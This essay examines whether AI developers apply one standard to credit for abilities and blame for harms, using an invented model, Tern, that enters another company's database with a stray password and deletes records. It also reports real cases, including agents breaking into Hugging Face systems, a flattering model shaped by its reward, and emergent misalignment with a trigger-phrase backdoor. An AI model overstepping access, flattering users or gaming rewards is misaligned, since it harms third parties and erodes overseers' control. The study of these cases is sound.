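# Taking credit for what AI can do and disowning the harm it causes

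## The accusation and the ideas needed to judge it

Critics accuse companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) of a double standard. The companies credit their own engineering for what their models can do, but when the same models cause harm, the companies say that the behaviour emerged in training, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that a user caused it.

In an invented case, a company called Larkfield releases a language model, Tern, with this launch post: "We built a model that can work its way through a blocked task, alone, for a whole day." Two months later, the company publishes an incident statement: "During a routine job the model unexpectedly used a password from an old file to enter another company's database, where it deleted records."

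In the launch post, the subject is "we" and the verb is "built". In the incident statement, the subject is "the model", and Larkfield is not mentioned. The statements could both be true, since Larkfield did build Tern and the deletion may well have astonished its staff. The accusation is that Larkfield applies two standards to the product of one process, not that it lied. It takes credit for Tern's persistence because it made Tern. When that persistence does damage, it gives reasons why it should not be blamed (we did not design this, we could not have known, the customer set it up badly), which might equally be reasons not to give it credit.

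Real wording can come close to Larkfield's. CBS News covered a set of disclosures by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, under the headline *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. In *‘Going rogue’*, a column for Fortune, Ahmed (2026) called talk of models that "go rogue" or "escape" convenient for the companies, since human responsibility seems to fade once the public believes that the software acts on its own. *The System From Nowhere*, an essay in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, makes the charge more sharply about a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the essay, OpenAI had removed the model's cybersecurity blocks, tested it on a machine with a live network connection, and then "acted surprised". The essay objects to three headlines, two with "went rogue" and one with "escaped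 containment", but all three come from news outlets and only one attributes its wording to OpenAI. They are therefore better evidence of how the press tells such stories than of how the company does. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, in Tech Policy Press, makes another version of the complaint, that the industry shifts responsibility to individual users.

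### Four meanings of "responsible"

A company can accept responsibility in one sense and deny it in another without contradicting itself. *Responsibility* (Tognazzini 2013) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate four senses, using the example of a guest who knocks over a vase at a party. The guest caused the breakage, but whether the guest deserves blame depends on whether it was, say, malice or an innocent stumble. Whether the guest must pay for the vase is a legal question. The fourth sense is a duty attached to a role, such as a parent's duty to care for a child, which exists before anything has gone wrong.

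Causing a result is the least demanding of these. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts an actor as causally responsible if it was *a* cause, even if it was not the main one. The actor's contribution must have been a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. By that test, Larkfield's training of Tern caused the deletion, and so did whoever left a password in an old file. The paper treats causation as necessary for both blame and legal liability, but not sufficient for either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. That person caused the explosion, but may not be to blame if there was no reason to expect one.

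A company can also owe compensation without being to blame. Under strict liability, a manufacturer owes money for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI providers as manufacturers for this purpose. Larkfield could pay the other company in full and still deny that it had done anything blameworthy. Duty matters because, according to Porter and colleagues, an actor that causes harm deserves blame only if it fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. If Larkfield had a duty to test how Tern handles other people's passwords, it had that duty on launch day.

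People do not ordinarily keep all these ideas separate. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, with 200 people each, on bail decisions that involved AI or human agents. Participants answered questions about eight notions of responsibility, and their answers fell into two clusters. One contained cause, blame, praise and liability, and the other contained tasks, obligations, authority and skill. Bail decisions are very different from launch posts, but the result is consistent with how easily people in public arguments move from "they made it" to "they are to blame for it".

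### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for deserving praise or blame. The control condition is that the person had enough control over the action. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) applies both conditions to praise as well as blame. Porter and colleagues adapt them to AI by asking whether the actor could practically have chosen not to be a cause of the result and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

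In the encyclopedia's running example for the knowledge condition, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But most philosophers think ignorance does not fully excuse someone who is at fault for it, as John might be if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread or walked past a sign above the button. Some, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, hold that John's ignorance is culpable only if he knew he was doing wrong at some earlier point, such as when he threw the booklet away. Applied to Larkfield, that demanding view would require evidence that somebody there skipped a test knowing it was wrong to do so. On the more common view, it is enough that a reasonable developer would have run the test.

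Philosophers also disagree about how precise the foresight must be. Some hold that John must have believed Mary might break her arm, or at least that something of exactly that kind might happen. Others, including Tognazzini, think it is enough if he believed somebody might get hurt. The difference matters a lot for AI. Plenty of people at Larkfield could have predicted that a model which gets past obstacles would sooner or later get past one it should have left alone, though nobody there could have predicted that password and that database.

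### How a language model is made

To apply either condition, we need to know which parts of a model people decide on. A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers that nobody sets by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides how such a model is made into stages, which overlap in practice.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers gather text from across the internet, clean and filter it, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's numbers over billions or trillions of examples so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People choose the data, the filters, the design of the network and the amount of computing power, but they do not choose the concepts that form inside the model or write out the abilities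 it ends up with.

The choice of training data can still have a large effect on how a model behaves. The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used models with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers and varied how much of the training text discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' scores for misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour at odds with what people want) from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened this effect without removing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists evidence that data selection greatly affects what a system can do and what it tends to do. These findings describe general tendencies, and the experiments used models that are small by current standards. Larkfield could not have predicted from these findings that Tern would pick up a stray password.

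Further training then shapes the pretrained model into something people can use. Developers give it examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, a method that scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. People choose what earns a high score but don't specify how the model should earn it, so it can learn behaviour far from what they intended. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT whose training rewarded positive responses to users, and which came to flatter them and encourage dangerous ideas. No one had asked for this behaviour, but people had chosen the reward that led to it. In Larkfield's case, suppose the reward was for finishing tasks in spite of obstacles. The model might then have treated a locked database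 as another obstacle to get past.

Developers also train models to behave well, with uneven results. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that such training depends heavily on which situations it covers. By his account, the agents in the Hugging Face incident respected a limit on manipulating people but did other things that were out of scope and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

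The developer alternates testing with this further training until it is satisfied with the results. People decide what to measure, what score is good enough and how long to keep testing. They still don't know how the model will act in a situation that no one set up. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments with sometimes surprising results, and says that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Suppose Larkfield measured how long Tern could keep working, but not what Tern does with someone else's password.

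At release, a company combines the model with other components, such as web access, filters that block harmful requests, and software that lets it act over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as the system OpenAI built around several models. People decide nearly everything at this stage, including which files the model can open and who monitors what it does after release. The developer does not control what customers ask for or what their files contain.

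People in the industry sum this up by calling AI "grown". In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compares the work to growing a plant. The grower picks the species and provides water, sunlight and a trellis, but cannot predict the exact shape. Similarly, AI developers choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but the mechanisms inside the model are "emergent", meaning that they appear without anyone designing them directly. Amodei's example of something a model does for reasons its makers cannot explain precisely is a useful ability, summarising a financial document. The description of AI as "grown" therefore applies to the abilities companies celebrate in launch posts as much as to the behaviour they regret in incident statements.

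### Who shares the credit and the blame

Larkfield is the *developer*, the company that trained the model. The *deployer* is a bookkeeping-software firm that built Tern into its product (one company can be both). The *user* is a bookkeeper who told Tern to clear a backlog of invoices, and the *victim* is the company whose records disappeared. Larkfield chose the rewards, the software firm gave Tern access to old files, and the bookkeeper gave it the task. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher whom Ahmed quotes, calls the usual result a "shell game", in which designer, deployer, business client and end user can all say that nobody really knows yet who is responsible.

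Blame in such a chain can fall on the person nearest the accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but as Porter and colleagues point out, she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. Law can also assign duties further up the chain, as the EU's AI Act does for developers and deployers separately. Such duties seem to matter in practice. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of responses to AI harms, found that large technology companies engaged with their role when a regulator had jurisdiction and applied pressure, but engaged superficially or not at all where no regulation covered the harm.

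Tern itself cannot share legal responsibility, because no legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person. It can neither owe a duty nor pay damages. Porter and colleagues also deny that such systems are moral agents, because the systems cannot choose to act differently. Lima and colleagues record that some scholars would hold AI systems responsible in their own right, but the consensus is against this view.

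Credit is also shared by a chain of contributors, though companies and critics argue about it less. If Tern clears the backlog overnight, the bookkeeper who framed the task, the firm that connected the files, and the people who wrote and cleaned the training text all contributed, but the "we" in the launch post includes none of them.

### Two claims and four positions

The claim that developers describe themselves selectively is about conduct, and researchers can look for evidence of it in what companies publish. Psychologists call this pattern self-serving attribution, in which people explain their successes by their own actions and their failures by outside causes. The claim that credit and blame have different conditions is about what anyone deserves, so counting launch posts could not settle it. Larkfield might write about itself with perfect candour and still deserve blame without credit,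 or write selectively and happen to reach the right verdict. A lopsided verdict also doesn't prove a double standard. If Larkfield had tested Tern's persistence a thousand times and had no reasonable way to anticipate the break-in, then the same conditions, applied evenly, would allow credit for the persistence and excuse the break-in.

The main positions on what developers deserve are these:

- Developers must accept for harms the same degree of control and foresight that they claim for abilities, a view that fits the argument of *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) that AI failures follow from human intentions even when no one can predict them exactly.
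- The same standard governs credit and blame, but harms are harder to foresee than abilities, so developers can fairly take more credit than blame.
- Credit and blame have different conditions: carelessness is enough for blame, for example, while credit takes effort, talent or sacrifice, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023) puts it for people who use generative AI.
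- No one has enough control or foresight to deserve either, which leaves a "responsibility gap" where there is harm and an "achievement gap" where there is success.

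## The case for one standard of control

The demand that developers accept for harms the control they claim for abilities is an appeal to consistency. Spelled out for Larkfield, the argument has four premises:

1. Credit and blame require the same degree of control and foresight.
2. A company, and not only the people who work for it, can have control and foresight of this kind.
3. Larkfield had as much control over the break-in, and as much foresight of it, as it had over Tern's useful persistence.
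4. In its launch post, Larkfield claimed enough control and foresight to deserve credit for the persistence.

If all four hold, Larkfield cannot keep the credit and also excuse itself for the break-in by saying it lacked control or could not have known. It could still escape blame in another way, such as by showing that it broke no duty to the other company.

### Guidance control

An influential theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza holds that praise and blame require the same kind of control. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) illustrates it with a driver who steers right, and the car goes right. Unknown to him, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He could not have done otherwise, but he did steer the car, as he would not have if he had jerked the wheel during a seizure. Fischer calls this *guidance control*.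 The driver lacks *regulative control*, the power to do otherwise, but the theory does not require it for moral responsibility.

Guidance control has two parts. First, the action has to come from a mechanism that responds to reasons, where "mechanism" means a way of deciding and acting, such as ordinary deliberation. This means that, in a suitable range of cases, a person with good reasons to act differently would recognise them and act on them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of an agoraphobic who sees that somebody in the street needs help but can hardly make himself go out. He recognises the reason, but his phobia stops him from acting on it. Second, the mechanism has to be the person's own. Someone under secret mind control might respond to reasons very well and still not be responsible for the result.

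This definition applies in the same way to good and bad actions. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, use two stories to defend that feature against the philosopher Susan Wolf, who holds that only blame requires the ability to do otherwise. In "Hero", Martha sees a child struggling in the sea and jumps in to save it. If she had considered staying on the beach, irresistible guilt would have driven her into the water anyway. In "Villain", Joe pushes a child off a pier to drown. Another man, Max, has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would have made him push if he had wavered, but Joe never wavers and the device does nothing. Fischer and Ravizza judge that Martha deserves praise and Joe deserves blame, although neither could have done otherwise.

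The stories are good evidence that praise and blame are alike in this one respect, but much weaker evidence that they are alike in every respect. Fischer and Ravizza allow that a narrower version of Wolf's view might survive. The stories also don't test foresight, since Martha and Joe both know what they are doing. *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* points out that Fischer and Ravizza allow that responsibility may have a separate knowledge requirement. So someone could fully accept guidance control and still dispute the foresight half of the first premise.

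Another objection is that although praise and blame depend on the same condition, we need better evidence that it is met before we blame. *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible* (Vilhauer, 2015) starts from the idea that harming people takes a stronger justification than benefiting them. In Vilhauer's example, the mere possibility of rain is reason enough to take an umbrella, but it doesn't excuse someone who owes help to a community in a drought from paying towards its well. Similarly, he argues, we may inflict seriously harmful blame only if nobody could reasonably doubt that the person acted freely. Praise that harms no one requires only a reasonable possibility that the person acted freely.

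If Vilhauer is right, the public could admire Larkfield on thin evidence of control and still need strong evidence before condemning it. But this helps Larkfield less than it seems to, because Vilhauer bases the high bar for blame on what people deserve as people, including the benefit of the doubt. Larkfield's engineers deserve that, but it is far from obvious that Larkfield does. He also has very severe blame in mind, such as execution, brutal imprisonment or a permanent stigma. And his principle is about how other people may treat Larkfield. It doesn't entitle Larkfield, which has the training records, to change its account of its own control between launch and two months later.

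### Whether a company can have guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about individual people, and a company has no brain to deliberate with. Hess (2014) argues in *The free will of corporations* that companies still act from mechanisms of their own that respond to reasons, and so can be morally responsible for what they do.

An example in *Do group agents have free will?* (2023) makes this more plausible. A company's board agrees to install a safety device if and only if the danger is serious, the device works and the company can afford it. The board votes on each claim separately. Every claim wins a majority, so the board is committed to installing the device, even though each director rejects one of the claims and therefore opposes installing it. The company has reached a judgment that none of its directors holds, and its procedure would have given a different answer if the reasons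 had been different.

The requirement that the mechanism be the company's own is harder to apply. For Fischer, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing themselves as the source of its effects and as fair targets for other people's reactions. They have to believe this, not just say it. If companies can have beliefs, Larkfield's launch post is only weak evidence that the company sees Tern's behaviour as its own doing, because companies write launch posts to sell things.

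Not everyone accepts that companies can be responsible at all. The philosopher Ish Haji, quoted in *Do group agents have free will?*, thinks that groups face an "uphill battle" to count as the ultimate originators of their actions, though guidance control does not obviously require that they be. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), a law review note, observes that the law holds companies criminally liable even though theorists have no satisfactory account of how a mindless entity could exercise free will. A reader who shares these doubts can apply the argument to the executives who approved Tern's training and release. But if Larkfield can't be blamed for the break-in because it is not an agent, it can't be praised for building Tern either.

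In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr regards holding the AI responsible as a dangerous mistake. Wasserziehr sees AI systems as tools built by people with clear and often corporate interests, and argues that the more we humanise these tools, the easier it becomes for their makers to dodge responsibility. Wasserziehr finds humanising language throughout the field's vocabulary, in "learning", "hallucinating" and "companions", and remarks that nobody traditionally called industrial machines "strong", though they lift far more than we can.

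Anyone who blames Larkfield as a company but calls Tern a mere tool has to explain the difference, because neither has a human mind. *Group agency and artificial intelligence* tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that a system has free will if it acts on goals, has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does. He proposes that we credit a system with these capacities when they best explain its behaviour, but he does not try to settle whether any current system qualifies. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, had already disagreed with earlier theorists who drew the same parallel. They argued that companies and AI agents differ too much for corporate responsibility to serve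 as a model for AI responsibility.

The consistency argument doesn't depend on whether Tern is an agent. If Tern were an agent and deserved the blame for the break-in, it would also deserve at least some of the credit for clearing the backlog. Larkfield would still be inconsistent in treating Tern as an agent in the incident statement and as a product in the launch post.

### Control through a trained system

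Tern, not Larkfield, used the stolen password, so the theory has to cover what people do through a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by counting an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They set two conditions. *Tracking* means that the system's behaviour changes with the relevant facts and human reasons. *Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may fairly hold that person to account for it.

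Their example of failed tracking is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Its answers were correct, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tern may be a similar case. Suppose training gave it a habit of getting past whatever was in the way, whoever owned it. On most days this looks like respect for permission, because most of the obstacles belong to the customer who set the task. But Tern is failing to track ownership on those days too. If that failure means Larkfield did not control the break-in, then Larkfield also did not control the good work that depended on the same habit. Larkfield might answer that ownership isn't a relevant reason on a day when Tern touches nobody else's systems, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the relevant reasons vary with the setting.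 I think this answer fails, because their condition also covers how the system would behave if the facts were different.

 A classifier that has never met a husky in the snow is still detecting the wrong thing.

Tracing applies even though nobody at Larkfield was controlling Tern at the moment of the break-in. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Larkfield's earlier choices were the rewards it set and the release it approved. Tracing can fail, though, when no single person both understands the system and feels answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same split could easily arise between Larkfield's engineers and the bookkeeping-software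 firm.

Tracking can't settle how to divide responsibility between those two companies. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises the worry that some moral reasons are reasons for everybody, so a system that responds to them is not responding to any particular person's reasons. Respect for other people's records is plausibly one of these reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also mention that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot then blame the coin. Comparing this to releasing an unpredictable model only partly supports a single standard. People who toss a coin and get lucky don't usually earn praise, which suggests that they can be blamed for a bad result without getting credit for a good one.

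### Reversing the outcome

Suppose Larkfield's launch post had also explained how the company did it. The company trained Tern on records of skilled workers finishing blocked jobs, rewarded it for finishing despite obstacles, tested it until it could work for a whole day, and released it ahead of competitors. We can check this explanation against the incident statement by keeping the four choices the same, changing only the result from a cleared backlog to a deleted database, and asking which choices still help explain what happened.

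| Choice | What it explains about the day's work | What it explains about the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Tern picked up many ways round an obstacle | Trying old passwords may be one of them, if the records include it |
| Reward for finishing | Tern kept going | Tern kept going when it met a locked database |
| Tests of working time | Larkfield knew that Tern had the ability | Larkfield had not looked at what Tern does with other people's passwords |
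| Early release | Customers got the product sooner | Tern was working in real files before anyone had looked |

The reward explains both results equally well, so Larkfield can't easily take credit for one and call the other an accident of training. Larkfield could check the records to see whether the data also explains both.

Testing is more complicated because the test that matters for the break-in is one Larkfield did not run. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* describes a man who sees a child in the sea and decides not to attempt a rescue. Unknown to him, the child is about to drown and he could not get there in time. He may be responsible for deciding not to try, but apparently not for failing to save the child. Similarly, if no feasible test would have revealed what Tern does with a stray password, Larkfield may be responsible for not testing, but not for failing to prevent the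 break-in.

Tern was able to do harm because Larkfield released it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) bases the control condition on this kind of choice. On its account, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person had control, because the commander could have chosen not to activate it. Larkfield likewise could have kept Tern in the laboratory. But this sets a very low bar for control. The software firm and the bookkeeper also chose to start Tern, and we can't infer from that choice what any of them could foresee.

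Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes a related argument about policy, that calling an output the system's "judgement" hides human choices about data, objectives, thresholds, interfaces and deployment. Responsibility looks more ambiguous when a system is said to have "decided" than when a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. The article adds that companies have strong incentives to market their products as intelligent or agentic, and that the same framing draws scrutiny away from how they do business. It recommends reserving "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal or material effects. This identifies who made the choices, but Larkfield would dispute that the limitation was "known", saying it had no idea Tern had it.

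Users are also part of the explanation. In Tech Policy Press, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado complain that companies design chatbots to sound confident and persuasive, then add a small notice telling users to check important information. They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wants to trust adults "to be responsible with the tool". The confident tone presumably helps sell the product, and it also helps explain why people believe its mistakes.

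The article accepts that users share responsibility, and that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for citing false information that AI had generated. But a lawyer's level of care helps to explain good court filings as well as bad ones, so a company that mentions the lawyer only when the filing is bad is applying two standards.

We can also reverse the test and apply the excuses for the break-in to the success. Nobody at Larkfield designed the break-in or the particular ways in which Tern gets past harmless obstacles. The customer contributed to the break-in by leaving a password in an old file, but Tern also needed the customer's files to clear the backlog. The excuse "We could not have known" is harder to apply to the success, because Larkfield had measured Tern's persistence before launch but may have had no comparable reason to expect the break-in. The third premise is therefore stronger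 for control than for foresight, and developers can reply that harms are harder to foresee than abilities.

### Praise for a product

Larkfield could also reject the comparison between credit and blame altogether. Someone who admires a fast car is not usually praising the manufacturer's moral character. Similarly, customers who admire Tern mean that it works well and that Larkfield is competent, whereas blame for the deleted records is moral. Fischer describes a prominent view that being responsible means being a fair target for attitudes such as gratitude, respect and resentment. The victim of the break-in may well resent Larkfield, but Larkfield probably wrote its launch post to win sales more than gratitude. If so, the credit and the blame may have no common scale, and the fourth premise is false as it stands.

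This seems right about most launch posts. It would be less convincing if Larkfield had written that Tern gives tired bookkeepers their evenings back, since that invites gratitude. But even ordinary praise for a product depends on a claim of fact. When Larkfield writes "we built a model that can work its way through a blocked task", readers will assume that the ability came from Larkfield's skill and will still be there tomorrow. The incident statement can contradict that claim about control, whether or not anyone's praise was moral. Still, we could not tell from that contradiction alone how much blame Larkfield deserves.

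### More blame or less credit

If Larkfield has claimed control over what training produced and also denied it, at least one of the claims is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. The false claim may be the one in the launch post, though critics of the industry tend to assume that it is the denial and that developers deserve more blame. Perhaps Larkfield should have written at launch that it set up a training process and got a useful ability that it only partly understands. The remedy would then be less credit, and some philosophers would say that nobody deserves any. A company that boasted at launch may also be telling the truth about an incident, since boasting is not evidence of negligence.

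To find out which claim is wrong, we need evidence beyond the two statements. If Larkfield's records showed that Tern had tried somebody else's password in a trial and that a manager approved the release anyway, that would be a reason to blame Larkfield more than it blamed itself. If its engineers had been astonished that Tern could work for a whole day, and could not say which change in training caused this, that would be a reason to give Larkfield less credit than it claimed. The evidence could support both conclusions.

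## The developers' case that harms are harder to foresee than abilities

Larkfield could accept that credit and blame require the same degree of foresight and still defend itself. It would argue that it had enough foresight about Tern's persistence, which it had tested, but not about the break-in.

This is a serious defence, partly because developers train models towards abilities they have decided to measure. If Larkfield rewards finished tasks, its engineers see the completion rate after every training run and can fix whatever lowers it. But many harms come from behaviour that nobody thought to score. It is also easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it is safe. A few hundred successful runs are enough to show that Tern can work through blocked tasks, but no number of harmless runs can show that it will never do damage.

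Harms also depend on the choices of users and attackers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that requests a model almost always refuses often have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, someone who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can't know who will try that many times or what they will ask for. Ordinary users make unpredictable choices too, such as leaving a password in an old file.

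A general-purpose system also has more uses than anyone can test. Twenty kinds of job, twenty kinds of file, twenty tools and twenty sets of permissions make 160,000 combinations, and users can make many different requests within each one. Apollo Research, which tests AI models and studies deceptive behaviour in them, wrote in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that we cannot predict what the next generation of models will do from evaluations of today's.

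But Larkfield's version of the defence compares measuring an ability with forecasting a harm. Larkfield knew about Tern's persistence at launch because it had looked for it in the trained model, but it had not looked for break-ins. To compare abilities and harms fairly, we should ask how well developers can predict each before training, and how much they can find out about each before release with the same effort.

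### Predictions made before training

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by fitting a curve to the results of smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It also used models with at most a thousandth of the computing power to forecast how well GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems. These forecasts were good for most levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI said that other abilities remained hard to predict. For example, models had been getting worse with size at a task that involved judging a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

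Researchers were already arguing about how common such surprises were. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) plotted several model families' scores against the computing power used to train them. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a set of arithmetic problems that included adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. The paper warned that risks might emerge in the same way.

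Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*. If errors are independent and only a fully correct answer gets credit, the expected score is *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden leap. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing or nearly so.

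This was a good reply to the idea that abilities appear from nowhere, but it helps developers only if they pick the right measure beforehand. Even then, prediction often fails. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale, and say that careful scoring removes only some of the irregularity. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise calls predicting performance on particular tasks an unsolved challenge. Prediction works better under controlled conditions, where, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple curve as computing power grows.

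Loss is still much easier to forecast than any particular ability. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody could have named those abilities in advance. So before training Tern, Larkfield could reasonably have predicted that it would be better than its predecessor, but would have had more trouble predicting that it could work for a whole day.

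The developers' case is therefore weak as a claim about what they know before training. If Larkfield learned of Tern's persistence through testing, it discovered the ability more than it foresaw it. Larkfield may still deserve credit for aiming at persistence and checking for it. But then the question about the break-in is how much Larkfield could have discovered by checking.

### Traits that nobody rewarded

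Some harmful behaviour is so far from what a developer was trying to do that it's hard to see what would have prompted a check. The standard example is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant writes code with security holes, without mentioning them. On eight selected open-ended questions about other topics, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

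Models trained on secure code stayed normal, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The second result suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Another version of the model wrote insecure code and gave misaligned answers only when a certain trigger phrase was present, so anyone testing it without the phrase would have missed the problem.

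Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the actual results very surprising. This is about the best evidence the developers' case could have, because the people best placed to foresee the effect did not. But it supports the excuse only for developers who trained a model on narrow examples of bad conduct before the paper came out in February 2025. Anyone who has done so since then has had a reason to check how the model behaves elsewhere.

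Researchers have since begun to work out why training strengthens traits that no one rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation that biologists use for natural selection. For a trait that can be read off a model's answers, such as flattery, it is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is how much more likely a training step has made that answer. ΔT is the resulting change in the average level of the trait. If the answers that training makes more likely also tend to show the trait, its average level rises, even though the reward does not depend on it.

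In their main test, they trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from another person, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on getting the sum right. When the hints in training had been right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint too, though nobody had set out to train it to defer to others. This makes sense in hindsight, because a model that is bad at arithmetic does better by copying a hint that is right half the time than by guessing among four options.

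The equation tracked the change closely, but it isn't quite a forecast, because Soubki and colleagues needed the model from both before and after each training step to calculate *ω*.

A developer has come closer to a real forecast. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes measurements that the company made before the reinforcement-learning stage. For each behaviour, it recorded how often the model already did it and how much better or worse than the alternatives it scored under the planned reward. It put both numbers into the equation

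dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, L is its log-odds (another way of expressing that share), g is its advantage under the reward, and κη is a constant fitted once, on a single completed run. A positive g means that training will amplify the behaviour, and a negative g means that training will suppress it.

With that one constant, a version of the equation predicted how much each component of the reward would improve across 318 training runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler method. The company also used the same constant to predict whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink, and changed the reward to suppress some of them. This is the most direct comparison available between forecasts of wanted and unwanted behaviour. Since one method worked for both, unwanted behaviour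 does not seem to be inherently unpredictable.

The misbehaviours that Reflection AI named were mild, though, such as unnecessary formatting. The company also had to think of a misbehaviour before it could measure it, and the starting measurements came from only a few dozen groups of answers, which could easily miss something rare. After Reflection AI trained a model to ask users for missing information during tasks, the model unexpectedly started asking pointless follow-up questions in ordinary conversation. The company noticed this afterwards and added penalties that reduced it.

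Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which appeared on 3 December 2026, is a more ambitious attempt. Van der Weij wrote it with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It sets out a framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more common. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many settings. Seeking reward is such a strategy because a model can try to work out what its grader wants on any task, whereas a trick for fixing spreadsheets helps only with spreadsheets. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking prevail even if it starts out very rare.

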